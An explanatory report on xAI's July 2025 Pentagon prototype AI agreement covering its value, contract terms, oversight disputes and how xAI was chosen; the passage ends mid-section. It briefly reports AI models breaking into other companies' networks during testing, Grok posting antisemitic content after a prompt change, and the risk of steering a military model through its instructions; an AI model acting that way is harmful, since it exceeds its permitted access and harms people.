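# xAI's July 2025 Pentagon award for frontier AI prototypes, worth up to $200 million

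## What the Pentagon awarded, to whom and for how much

On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with four American artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, to build prototype AI systems for the military. Each agreement is worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading data analysis and AI through the department, made the awards. CDAO (2025) called the four "frontier AI" companies, a term for developers of the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

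Only three of the awards were new. DefenseScoop reported that the department had already listed a $200 million agreement with OpenAI on 16 June. The next day, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) to expect partnerships with other frontier companies within weeks.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, which made it the youngest of the four. Its product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, and Musk merged the company with the social network X in March 2025. Before the award, he had spent months in the White House leading a drive to cut federal spending, then quarrelled publicly with President Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the new agreement therefore expanded Musk's federal business at an odd moment. It also came days after Grok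 had produced a run of antisemitic posts. xAI has since become a wholly owned subsidiary of Musk's rocket company under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), which set the closing for 2 February 2026.

### What the Pentagon wanted

CDAO's stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic workflow is a task that an AI system carries out over several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gave the example of a vacation, for which a chatbot can draft the itinerary and suggest hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with the customer's credit card. The military had already tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted, but did not prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without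 human authorization.

Albon noted that the Pentagon named no particular missions for the program, although it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, planning campaigns, logistics and data collection. CDAO's chief, Doug Matty, spoke of warfighting, intelligence, business and "enterprise information systems", which cover most of a defense department's work.

CDAO also described a "commercial-first" approach, meaning that the department would start from products that companies already sell and adapt them. Staff at the combatant commands and in the Secretary's office could already use commercial language models through an Army service called the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. The new awards were meant to go beyond this access by bringing in the companies' own engineers and technology. They were also meant to give the department experience with the newest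 models and teach the companies what the military needs.

The other recipients described the work more concretely. Anthropic expected to build prototypes by training its models further on the department's data, to help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and to exchange performance data with them. Google promised its specialized AI chips and agent-building software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

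### How a prototype agreement works

The awards are legally prototype other transaction agreements, though press reports and CDAO itself called them contracts. The name comes from statutes that let some agencies make binding deals "other than" ordinary procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code authorizes these agreements for military prototypes. Congress wanted the Pentagon to be able to try new technology before buying it in quantity, and to work with firms that would otherwise refuse the accounting and paperwork of defense contracting.

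The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, does not govern these agreements, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms on matters such as intellectual property, payment and audits. A rejected competitor also has much less room to protest to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about ordinary contract awards. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, a commercial database's record of the agreement attributed here to xAI, reflects these looser rules. It lists the agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, which dictate how large contractors record their costs, and lists no requirement for a subcontracting plan, the usual promise to pass some work to smaller firms.

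The department must still use competition as far as practicable. Normally, it must also either involve a "nontraditional" contractor to a significant extent or get other parties to pay at least a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is roughly a firm that has not recently done defense work under the full cost-accounting rules. HigherGov lists significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding for this agreement, so the department evidently used the first option.

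If the department used competitive procedures to choose the company, and the company successfully completes the prototype, the department may give it a follow-on production contract without holding another competition. That contract can be far larger than the prototype agreement. The database entry for this award is marked "Competed", by way of a program solicitation, which is the label such a follow-on would need. However, the field for the number of bidders is marked "Not Applicable", so the entry doesn't show how much competition there was.

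### The notice and the money

The Department of Defense published the terms in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), one of its daily lists of larger awards. The list's three CDAO entries, for xAI, Anthropic and Google, are identical except for the recipient's name, address and agreement number.

Each entry is for a "fixed amount" agreement, meaning the price is set in advance rather than based on what the company spends. The value is listed as $200,000,000, the same figure given as a ceiling in CDAO's announcement. The company is to develop prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning both combat and the Pentagon's office work. The work is to take place mainly in and around Washington, with completion estimated for July 2026.

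The Pentagon initially obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 from the 2025 budget for research, development, testing and evaluation. The $200 million ceiling only limits how much the government may pay. OpenAI's June award had the same ceiling and the same initial obligation, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which reproduces the Pentagon's earlier notice.

| Company | Recipient in the notice | Agreement number | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
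|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (inferred) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| All four | | | $800,000,000 | $7,999,992 |

The department had therefore committed about 1% of the ceiling to each company, and just under $8 million of a possible $800 million in all. Calling xAI's award "a $200 million contract" without "up to" overstates the initial commitment about a hundredfold. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the $800 million total depended on CDAO using all its options, which nobody had guaranteed.

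Federal contracts routinely start with a small obligation against a large maximum, so the 1% is not evidence that the Pentagon had doubts. On the same day, the Air Force awarded two contracts for maintaining Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, one worth up to $419 million with $301,308 obligated, the other up to $464 million with $15,000 obligated. Those are a different type of contract, under which the government adds money with each order, but they show that the initial obligation is a poor guide to eventual spending.

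NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition* (July 2025) gave each award a "floor" of $2 million and a ceiling of $200 million, with the payout depending on how the partnership went. The official notice includes no floor, and the $2 million is almost certainly the obligated $1,999,998, rounded up. The small sum also fits the initial work, since the department told NBC News that each company would spend several weeks talking to officials about their problems and scoping possible prototypes.

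The notice lists separate agreements with the four companies, each with its own number and funding. Washington Technology's early account, *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, incorrectly described the companies as competing for task orders under a shared contract. When contractors were to compete for orders, the department said so, as it did in the same day's list for two firms that refinish metal for the Army.

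### AIQ Phase LLC

The name xAI appears nowhere in the contract notice. The third CDAO recipient is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco.

This appears to be xAI's award, by elimination. CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July. OpenAI had received its agreement in June. The contract list for 14 July has three CDAO agreements, two of which went to Anthropic and Google. The third went to a company with an unfamiliar name, and xAI is the only one of the four left. The four agreement numbers also run in sequence, from 0012 to 0015.

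This reasoning is strong, but it is still an inference, and it does not establish how AIQ Phase is related to xAI. The firm could be an xAI subsidiary set up for government work or a separate company acting on xAI's behalf. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase* describes a Wyoming company founded in May 2024 that first registered for federal awards on 1 July 2025, two weeks before the announcement. The timing is consistent with a company prepared for this deal, but the profile does not mention xAI.

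The only direct link between xAI and AIQ Phase comes from a poor source. Ithildin's *xAI*, a page on an anonymous research site, lists AIQ Phase's registered address as an xAI office in Palo Alto. The same page places a November 2025 activation date "two weeks before" a July 2025 award, which casts doubt on its handling of records. The address still needs to be checked against the federal registration. For now, it is very likely that AIQ Phase received xAI's award, and a reasonable guess that xAI owns AIQ Phase.

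### How long it runs, and what has happened since

The notice estimated completion in July 2026, but the procurement entry lists the agreement as running from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. The later date is unlikely to be a typing error in the database, because HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same dates for Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic called its award a two-year agreement. The simplest reading is that July 2026 was the target for the first round of prototypes and the agreement expires in July 2027. If so, xAI's agreement is still in force in December 2026, unless one side has ended it early.

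The entry for AIQ Phase was last changed on 15 August 2025, too early to show whether the department has since committed more money to xAI. It lists the award's potential value as $1,999,998 also, without the other $198 million. Probably the two sides had agreed and priced only the first piece of work, and anything further would require an amendment.

OpenAI's entry is more recent and offers a rough comparison. By 31 March 2026, nine months in, the department had extended OpenAI's end date from June 2026 to June 2027 but raised the recorded value by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. The recorded value of xAI's award may also have barely changed, though OpenAI's figures cannot prove it, and spending on related work may be recorded under other agreements.

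Contract papers that the government released in 2026 after a lawsuit include amendments that added new deliverables to the July 2025 deals, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government blacked out the descriptions. The department also reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to put their tools on classified networks. The Intercept does not describe these as production contracts, so it would be premature to conclude that xAI's prototype award has led to one.

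The Pentagon made Grok available to many more of its staff on 31 August 2026, when it added the model to GenAI.mil, its internal website for using commercial AI models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the supplier is now called Starshield AI and that Grok was cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Her report does not link the rollout to the July 2025 agreement, so any payments for it should not be counted toward the $200 million without evidence that they were made under that agreement.

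### The civilian deals

xAI contributed to a common confusion by announcing two things at once. On the day of the Pentagon award it launched Grok for Government, a line of products for public bodies. The line included custom models for national security customers, engineers to help install them, and versions for classified settings, according to GovConWire. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported the Pentagon deal and the new government business together, as xAI had presented them.

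In the same announcement, xAI said that "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now buy its products, as quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. That access came from a listing on the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges common purchases for the rest of the government, and not from CDAO. The schedule is in effect a catalog that agencies can order from but don't have to.

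A second GSA deal followed in September 2025. It let any federal agency use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months for a single charge of $0.42, and the offer was valid until March 2027. Musk reportedly picked 42 as a nod to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. GSA added that xAI would assign engineers to help agencies get started. The price was a token one, as were competitors' prices under the same program. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 and Google $0.47. xAI presumably expected to make its money on upgrades, since the deal gave agencies a path to fuller subscriptions built to federal and Pentagon security standards.

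Under the CDAO agreement, the Pentagon pays xAI to develop new prototypes, whereas agencies using the GSA deals get a finished product at list price or for almost nothing. The $200 million ceiling applies only to the CDAO agreement.

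## What the released contract papers require

The Pentagon described xAI's work in a single sentence in its July 2025 notice. Much more became public on 8 September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers from the Pentagon's agreements with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The news site had sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, published the papers on its website.

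The set contains paperwork from the original deals and later amendments, much of which the government blacked out. It includes xAI's prototype agreement, but The Intercept did not list the xAI papers individually or quote any term unique to the company. xAI did not comment or answer questions. The known details of xAI's duties therefore come from wording it shares with the other three companies. The article doesn't mention AIQ Phase, so who signed for xAI remains unclear from it.

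### Duties common to all four companies

The contract mainly requires xAI to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from combat and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. That covers almost anything a military might do with a language model, so we can't tell from the wording alone what xAI built.

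A clause on "information sharing" covers more than a normal software sale would. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and brief officials on how the models perform, what people use them for, and how the companies expect the technology to develop. In return, the Pentagon may share its plans for adopting AI, benchmark datasets (standard sets of test problems) for military tasks, and briefings on its operations and the threats it faces.

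The benchmarks matter because a company that sells a general chatbot knows little about where the chatbot fails on military work. Its engineers can use test problems from the customer to measure those failures, adjust the model and test it again. The agreements call this "iterative refinement" and apply it to areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Besides supplying frontier AI, xAI and the other three companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting it. Their engineers and policy experts join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation.

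Some of the more striking duties appear only in the reporting on Google, which agreed to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings, and to lead several seminars on responsible AI. xAI may have similar duties, but there's no evidence of them yet.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of machine learning, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first explicit account of how closely these companies work with the Pentagon. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that covered "autonomous systems", which in her view casts doubt on those limits.

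The shared clauses clearly support Goodfriend's view that the relationship is close. Few software customers brief a vendor on their operations or ask it to help write their strategy. The clauses are weaker evidence that the work involves killing. An "autonomous system" could be a drone that picks its own targets or a program that repairs a network without waiting for a person. None of the shared wording that The Intercept quoted mentions targeting, although the blacked-out passages might. The concern has some basis, since The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model to help identify targets in Iran, but that report does not show what xAI's prototypes do.

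### Forecasting their own risks

The companies must also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers their future products might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers have advanced forecasting methods and "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. Their forecasts would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

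There is a good case for this, because a developer can test a model months before anyone outside the company sees it, and it knows what it plans to train next. If a coming model were far better than the last at finding software flaws, the Pentagon would want to know before the release because it has networks to defend, and only the developer could tell it that early.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the arrangement "a very concerning development". She argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. She said the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned their fitness for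 the job because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

Khlaaf's point about the conflict of interest is strong, because a company has reason to understate a danger that might delay a sale and to exaggerate a rival's progress if that might speed one up. Her further claim that AI companies are taking over "the arbitration of risk determinations" goes beyond the wording The Intercept quoted, which gives them an advisory role and leaves the decisions to the Pentagon. The break-ins are evidence for both sides, because the developers failed to control their models but also knew things about them that outsiders had to learn from the developers' disclosures.

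The Pentagon could ask for both early warnings from developers and independent testing, but The Intercept did not report any requirement for an outside check on the developers' forecasts. The contracts use the same wording to praise all four companies' forecasting, so the praise is little evidence that xAI, then two years old, was good at it.

### The amendments and the oversight section

The later amendments added deliverables, the items a company must hand over, but the government blacked them out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept did not specify which of them, if any, were xAI's.

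On 6 February 2026, OpenAI signed a document accepting an expanded version of its contract, but the value HigherGov lists for its award barely changed. xAI's work could therefore also have changed even if the listed value of its award stayed flat.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over one of these amendments. The company refused to let the military use its models on classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating it a "supply chain risk" and banning government use of its services. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but in September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military was about to complete its move to other suppliers.

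OpenAI signed its own amendment for classified networks on 27 February. The amendment lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff install and use its system. It also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI or Google papers released so far.

The released papers do not show whether xAI agreed to less oversight than OpenAI. OpenAI's oversight section is in an amendment for classified use. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, and no further release appears to have followed by early December 2026. If an oversight section came with the move to classified networks, xAI's would be in those unreleased papers. The title of OpenAI's section, "System Oversight", could mean that OpenAI has a right to monitor how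 the military uses its models, or that the military has a right to inspect OpenAI's work.

The terms seem to vary between companies. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own. xAI's terms could resemble either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was guessing about a rival while defending his own deal, so his remark is poor evidence of what xAI signed.

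### The disputed OpenAI papers

At least one of the released papers may not be a real contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described an amended OpenAI agreement, labeled P00003, that called for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial chatbots refuse some requests on safety grounds, and these models would do so as rarely as possible.

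OpenAI responded that the paper was an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the language, and that the final agreement omitted it. But The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the released papers is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the paper was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the paper "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

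The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account is the separate document of 6 February, in which the company agreed to an expanded P00003. That proves it accepted some version of the amendment, but not that it accepted this one. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. A spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would still be true if a later amendment had replaced it. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Only the final P00003 could settle the matter, and neither side has provided it. (The Intercept has also been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, as it disclosed in the article.)

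The same mistake could have affected xAI's papers, so an unusual clause found in only one xAI document might be something the Pentagon proposed and xAI turned down. The shared duties are better supported, since The Intercept found them in the papers of all four companies and nobody has disputed them.

### Contracts as a limit on military AI

Two months before the release, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the terms that are still missing. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July 2026, she requested the full contract language for eight companies whose technology the Pentagon had accepted for its classified networks on 1 May (Warren, 2026). One was SpaceX, which by then included xAI. She also asked whether all eight had the same terms, what safeguards covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of competing models.

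In one question about xAI alone, Warren asked how the language the company accepted for classified work in February 2026 differed from the terms announced in May. xAI may therefore have two sets of classified terms in addition to the 2025 prototype agreement. She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. The papers released in September contained little of this information for xAI, because the only classified-network contract among them was OpenAI's.

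Even complete disclosure would not settle how well a contract can govern military use of AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argued that procurement is a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman pointed out that a contract binds only its signatories and involves no public debate. The government is also usually the first to decide whether a particular use is lawful, and a company that disagrees can normally seek a remedy only after the military has used the system.

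Prototype agreements like xAI's make this problem worse. The Contract Disputes Act gives companies with ordinary federal contracts a set procedure for challenging the government. The act does not cover other transaction agreements like xAI's, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If xAI's agreement prohibits some use of Grok and the military goes ahead anyway, xAI's options depend on a disputes clause that nobody has reported on.

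The Pentagon has also tried to remove such prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman read this as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms. xAI's agreement was probably still in force when that deadline passed in July, so it may now include the language, though no released paper confirms this.

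Others see more value in contracts. Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, argued that restrictions on use are ordinary in defense contracts, which counts against the idea that a supplier oversteps by asking for them. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observed that the Pentagon buys so much technology that its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military. Neither point answers Tillipman's objection about enforcement. Even an ordinary restriction can be hard to enforce once the model runs on a classified network. If Pentagon terms do spread to other buyers, there is more reason to publish them.

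Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) similarly urged Congress to set legal limits on military AI, and the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. When Google signed its classified deal in April, Axios wrote that Congress was far from passing any such limits.

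Existing law, including the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, applies to the military's use of Grok whatever xAI's contract contains. But that law has large gaps. Warren noted that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite its directives, though, and Warren asked Hegseth whether it planned to.

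## How xAI came to be included

The contract papers that The Intercept described do not explain why CDAO chose xAI. The fullest public account is an NBC News report by David Ingram and Ben Goggin, published on 22 July 2025, eight days after the award. They reported that xAI was a late addition to a program in development since the Biden administration. Their main source was Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for AI at CDAO.

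### Parham's account

Parham told NBC that work on the program began in October 2024, after an order from President Biden. He spent about five months on it and left the department in March 2025. According to him, nobody from X or xAI had been in talks about it by then.

Parham is a good witness for those five months. He gave his name, he worked on the program, and as a technical lead he would probably have heard about talks with a company whose models the office might use. He could still have missed something, because an approach from Musk would more likely have gone to the top of the department than to the technical staff.

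His account can't cover the four months between his departure and the award, when CDAO apparently added xAI. It therefore supports the claim that CDAO added xAI late, but doesn't explain why it did so. Four months is also not especially short for an agreement exempt from most purchasing rules.

AIQ Phase registered for federal awards only two weeks before the announcement, which is also consistent with a late start. The award date is weaker evidence because CDAO added Anthropic and Google on the same day, as DefenseScoop reported.

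The story changed as others repeated it. In September 2025 a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, described Parham as "a former Pentagon contracting official", which made him sound like someone who knew how the department picked its suppliers. The release also credited "analysts" with saying that xAI lacked the reputation or track record that usually leads to lucrative government contracts, though NBC's reporters had said this in their own voice.

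The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* went further and treated Parham and the "contracting official" as two people. It attributed both the comment that the award "came out of nowhere" and the remark about xAI's reputation to the official. Readers of these versions could think the account came from two insiders and some independent analysts, when it came from one former employee.

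Warren's letter also overstated what Parham had said. Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* says Warren cited reports that the department had not considered xAI for such contracts before March. Parham said only that there had been no discussions, and officials can consider a company before talking to it.

The remark about xAI's reputation is fair, since the company was two years old and had little government business. But it is weak evidence of favoritism, because the Pentagon uses prototype agreements partly to reach companies without a record in defense.

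### Reasons for suspicion

Musk worked in the White House as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers, and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting drive. He left in May 2025, about halfway through the period in which CDAO added his company to the program. Federal law prohibits government employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in official decisions that affect their own finances.

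Musk's position also gave him access to sensitive data on contracting, national security and federal personnel, according to Warren's office. In her letter, as quoted by MeriTalk, Warren wrote that Musk and his companies "may be improperly benefitting" from what he had learned about the Pentagon. Early knowledge of CDAO's plans, and of what it thought the other companies lacked, could have helped xAI a great deal. Knowing rivals' prices would have been of little use, since all four awards had the same ceiling. Nobody has shown that Musk passed on any such information.

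A person briefed on xAI's strategy told The Information that the company planned to turn agencies' data into models and applications for sale to the government. This claim comes from one unnamed source, and the data could have been what agencies would hand over as customers. It does not show that xAI received anything through DOGE.

Ithildin, the anonymous research site, cites a May 2025 Reuters report that DOGE staff had been pushing federal agencies to adopt Grok. If the report is right, people working under Musk were promoting his product from inside the government while CDAO was choosing its suppliers. The site's summary doesn't connect this pressure to CDAO.

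Musk also kept friends in the administration after he left. Mathews reported that Katie Miller, an ally of his there and the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had since joined xAI. On the day of the award, she promoted its government business on social media.

Musk's position could have improperly influenced the selection of xAI even if he asked for nothing. An official choosing companies in April 2025 knew that Musk's team was canceling contracts and cutting staff across the government. That official might have thought it risky to leave xAI off a list of leading AI developers, and including it cost the department only about $2 million at first. If the official included xAI for that reason, there may be no email or meeting that shows it.

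CDAO has not publicly explained why it chose xAI. When reporters asked how the office had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, a defense official gave a general statement about managing risk and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official said the department would assess the models' risks and opportunities "as part of" the prototype work, which suggests that CDAO did not base its choices on finished tests. The office said equally little about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its silence is not evidence of a special problem with xAI.

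### Warren's questions

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025. Her letter drew on the NBC report and on Grok's antisemitic posts, and she called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling" among the four. Her office listed five main questions, to be answered by 24 September:

- whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee;
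- whether the contract had gone through a "DOGE review";
- what work xAI was to do;
- how the department planned to use Grok in its operations;
- who would be accountable for operational or security failures that Grok caused.

The first two are directly relevant to how CDAO chose xAI. In a DOGE review, the cost-cutting operation Musk had led would have been checking a contract for his own company. Even a review after he left in May would have raised the question of whether his former staff could be impartial.

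Warren also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three, a useful question because special treatment would be easiest to see by comparison. However, her press secretary told DefenseScoop that Warren had not sent the Pentagon a letter about the other companies (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*). If CDAO approached Google or Anthropic as informally as critics suspect it approached xAI, questions about xAI alone could make an ordinary practice look like a favor.

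She also worried about competition after the award. Her office said there was no indication that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use data related to national security and his competitors. Without such limits, she argued, the government could find it hard to switch suppliers later.

The Pentagon's only known public response came from a spokesperson, who said, "For Congressional correspondence, the department responds directly to the author." It may have answered Warren privately, but no reply appears to have become public. There is also no sign of a review by the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, though a public reply or a review could exist without having attracted attention.

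The 14 July notice was already public in September, when DefenseScoop wrote that no contracting records for the four deals were online. But a search of the notice for "xAI" would have found nothing.

### Reasons to think the choice was ordinary

CDAO had said in June that it wanted to work with frontier companies besides OpenAI. A buyer with several suppliers can compare their models and is less exposed if one raises its prices, falls behind or refuses a particular kind of work. Few American companies were training leading models in mid-2025, so excluding xAI would also have needed an explanation.

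Grok's performance could also be an innocent explanation for the timing. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, scored at or near the top of widely used public tests, whereas the company's earlier models had mostly trailed the leaders. Officials drawing up a list therefore had more reason to call xAI in spring 2025 than in late 2024. By that spring, Parham had left or was about to leave. Grok 4 scored better still, but xAI released it only days before the award, probably too late to affect the choice.

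The civilian side of government also reached xAI last. GSA described Grok as the "final frontier model" to join its range of AI offerings when it announced its own deal in September 2025. The agency had told Fortune in July that it welcomed "all American companies and models" that accepted its terms. This fits the explanation that xAI was simply a newcomer that agencies added after dealing with its larger rivals. It is not independent proof, since GSA worked under the same administration and DOGE staff may have pressed GSA as well.

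xAI's terms in the Department of Defense notice matched its rivals' too. If Musk had arranged a special deal, it was not a richer one. This argument only goes so far, because the favor could have been a place in the program. Officials who added a company late for political reasons would probably have given it the same standard agreement as everyone else.

Musk and Trump began feuding in June 2025, when Musk attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies, which had won more than $38 billion of government work over the years. Musk in turn suggested decommissioning SpaceX's Dragon capsule, NASA's main way of getting astronauts to the International Space Station. He later apologized for some of his more combative messages, according to The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors*. The award came a few weeks after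 that quarrel, so it is hard to see it as a favor from the president.

Musk's feud with Trump is good evidence against a favor from Trump in June or July. It is much weaker evidence against one in April or May, when Musk still had his government post and CDAO may already have settled on xAI. It is also little evidence about Musk's relations with Pentagon officials, who may not have shared Trump's hostility.

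On balance, the ordinary explanation accounts well for why xAI was a plausible candidate, but it doesn't rule out that Musk's position helped the company win the award. Most of the known facts fit both accounts. In either case, we would expect a late addition on standard terms with no public explanation.

### What "competed" does and doesn't establish

The procurement record on HigherGov describes the award as "Competed" and "full & open", but those terms don't necessarily mean that xAI beat other companies. The record lists a program solicitation, which is roughly a public or semi-public call in which an agency describes what it needs and invites companies to propose something. The agency can accept several proposals and, unlike with bids to build a bridge, need not rank them against each other.

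These entries are some evidence of competition, because the Pentagon can make such agreements without it. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied to a senior DOD official*, reported on a no-bid $281 million consulting deal that used the same kind of legal instrument. CDAO at least recorded xAI's award as competitive. HigherGov has the same entries for Anthropic, so there is no sign in the record that xAI was included by a different route.

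But the label is the buying office's own description. A single user account created, last modified and approved the entry, which contains no evidence of an outside check. The field for a related opportunity, where a link to the solicitation might appear, reads "None". The record also omits who else applied, when xAI applied and how officials judged its proposal.

A contract can also be called competitive when only one offer was received. In the Pentagon's list for 14 July 2025, the Air Force described a $172 million task order for BAE Systems as a competitive acquisition with one offer received. The Navy's order for radar-reflective chaff was a "full and open competition", also with one offer. Many other entries include whether the contract was competed, and some include the number of offers, but the three CDAO entries include neither.

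The record therefore doesn't show whether the process was fair. It is equally consistent with xAI answering a call for proposals and passing the same review as its rivals, and with officials deciding they wanted xAI and then asking it for a proposal to put the paperwork in order.

### The records that would settle it

The solicitation's date, closing date and rules on who could apply would show whether xAI came in through a process open to everyone. If the call was still open in the spring of 2025, xAI's late arrival needs no special explanation. If it had closed before Parham left, someone must have reopened it or made an exception.

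xAI's submission, with the date on which CDAO received it, would narrow this down further. A proposal from April would put the application in Musk's time at the White House, while one from late June would place it after the break with Trump. The public may have to wait for it, because federal law lets the Pentagon withhold proposals for this kind of agreement for five years.

The selection memo, or whatever document CDAO used to record its reasons, is more important. It should identify who evaluated xAI, what they compared it with and who made the final decision. Reading it beside the memos for Anthropic and Google would show whether xAI met the same standard. If an official included xAI without being asked, this is also the document most likely to reveal it, through unusually thin reasons or a record of someone senior overruling the evaluators.

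The last relevant evidence is any record of contact between Musk or DOGE staff and the people running the program, including emails, calendars and records of a DOGE review, along with any paperwork in which Musk agreed to stay out of matters involving xAI. A clear recusal and calendars showing no such contact would remove much of the reason for suspicion, though they would not rule out a private phone call. A meeting about the program in April or May 2025 would add to the suspicion, however good Grok's test scores were.

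## Whether Grok was fit for military use

Days before the Pentagon announced the award, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized on 12 July 2025 and blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok prone to echo users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

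Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gave DefenseScoop a different explanation. She said xAI's own team had updated the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question, to nudge Grok toward a particular view. Both accounts place the fault outside the model. A Pentagon version could run with other instructions and without posts from X, so the episode is poor evidence of how that version would behave, though it is better evidence about xAI, which changed a public product without catching the problem first. Khlaaf also saw a security risk, since a company or an enemy could steer a military model in the same way.

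### The objections

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the contract "wrong" and "dangerous" on the Senate floor the day after the announcement. He wanted the administration to explain how the deal came about, what its terms were, and why national security didn't merit "a higher standard".

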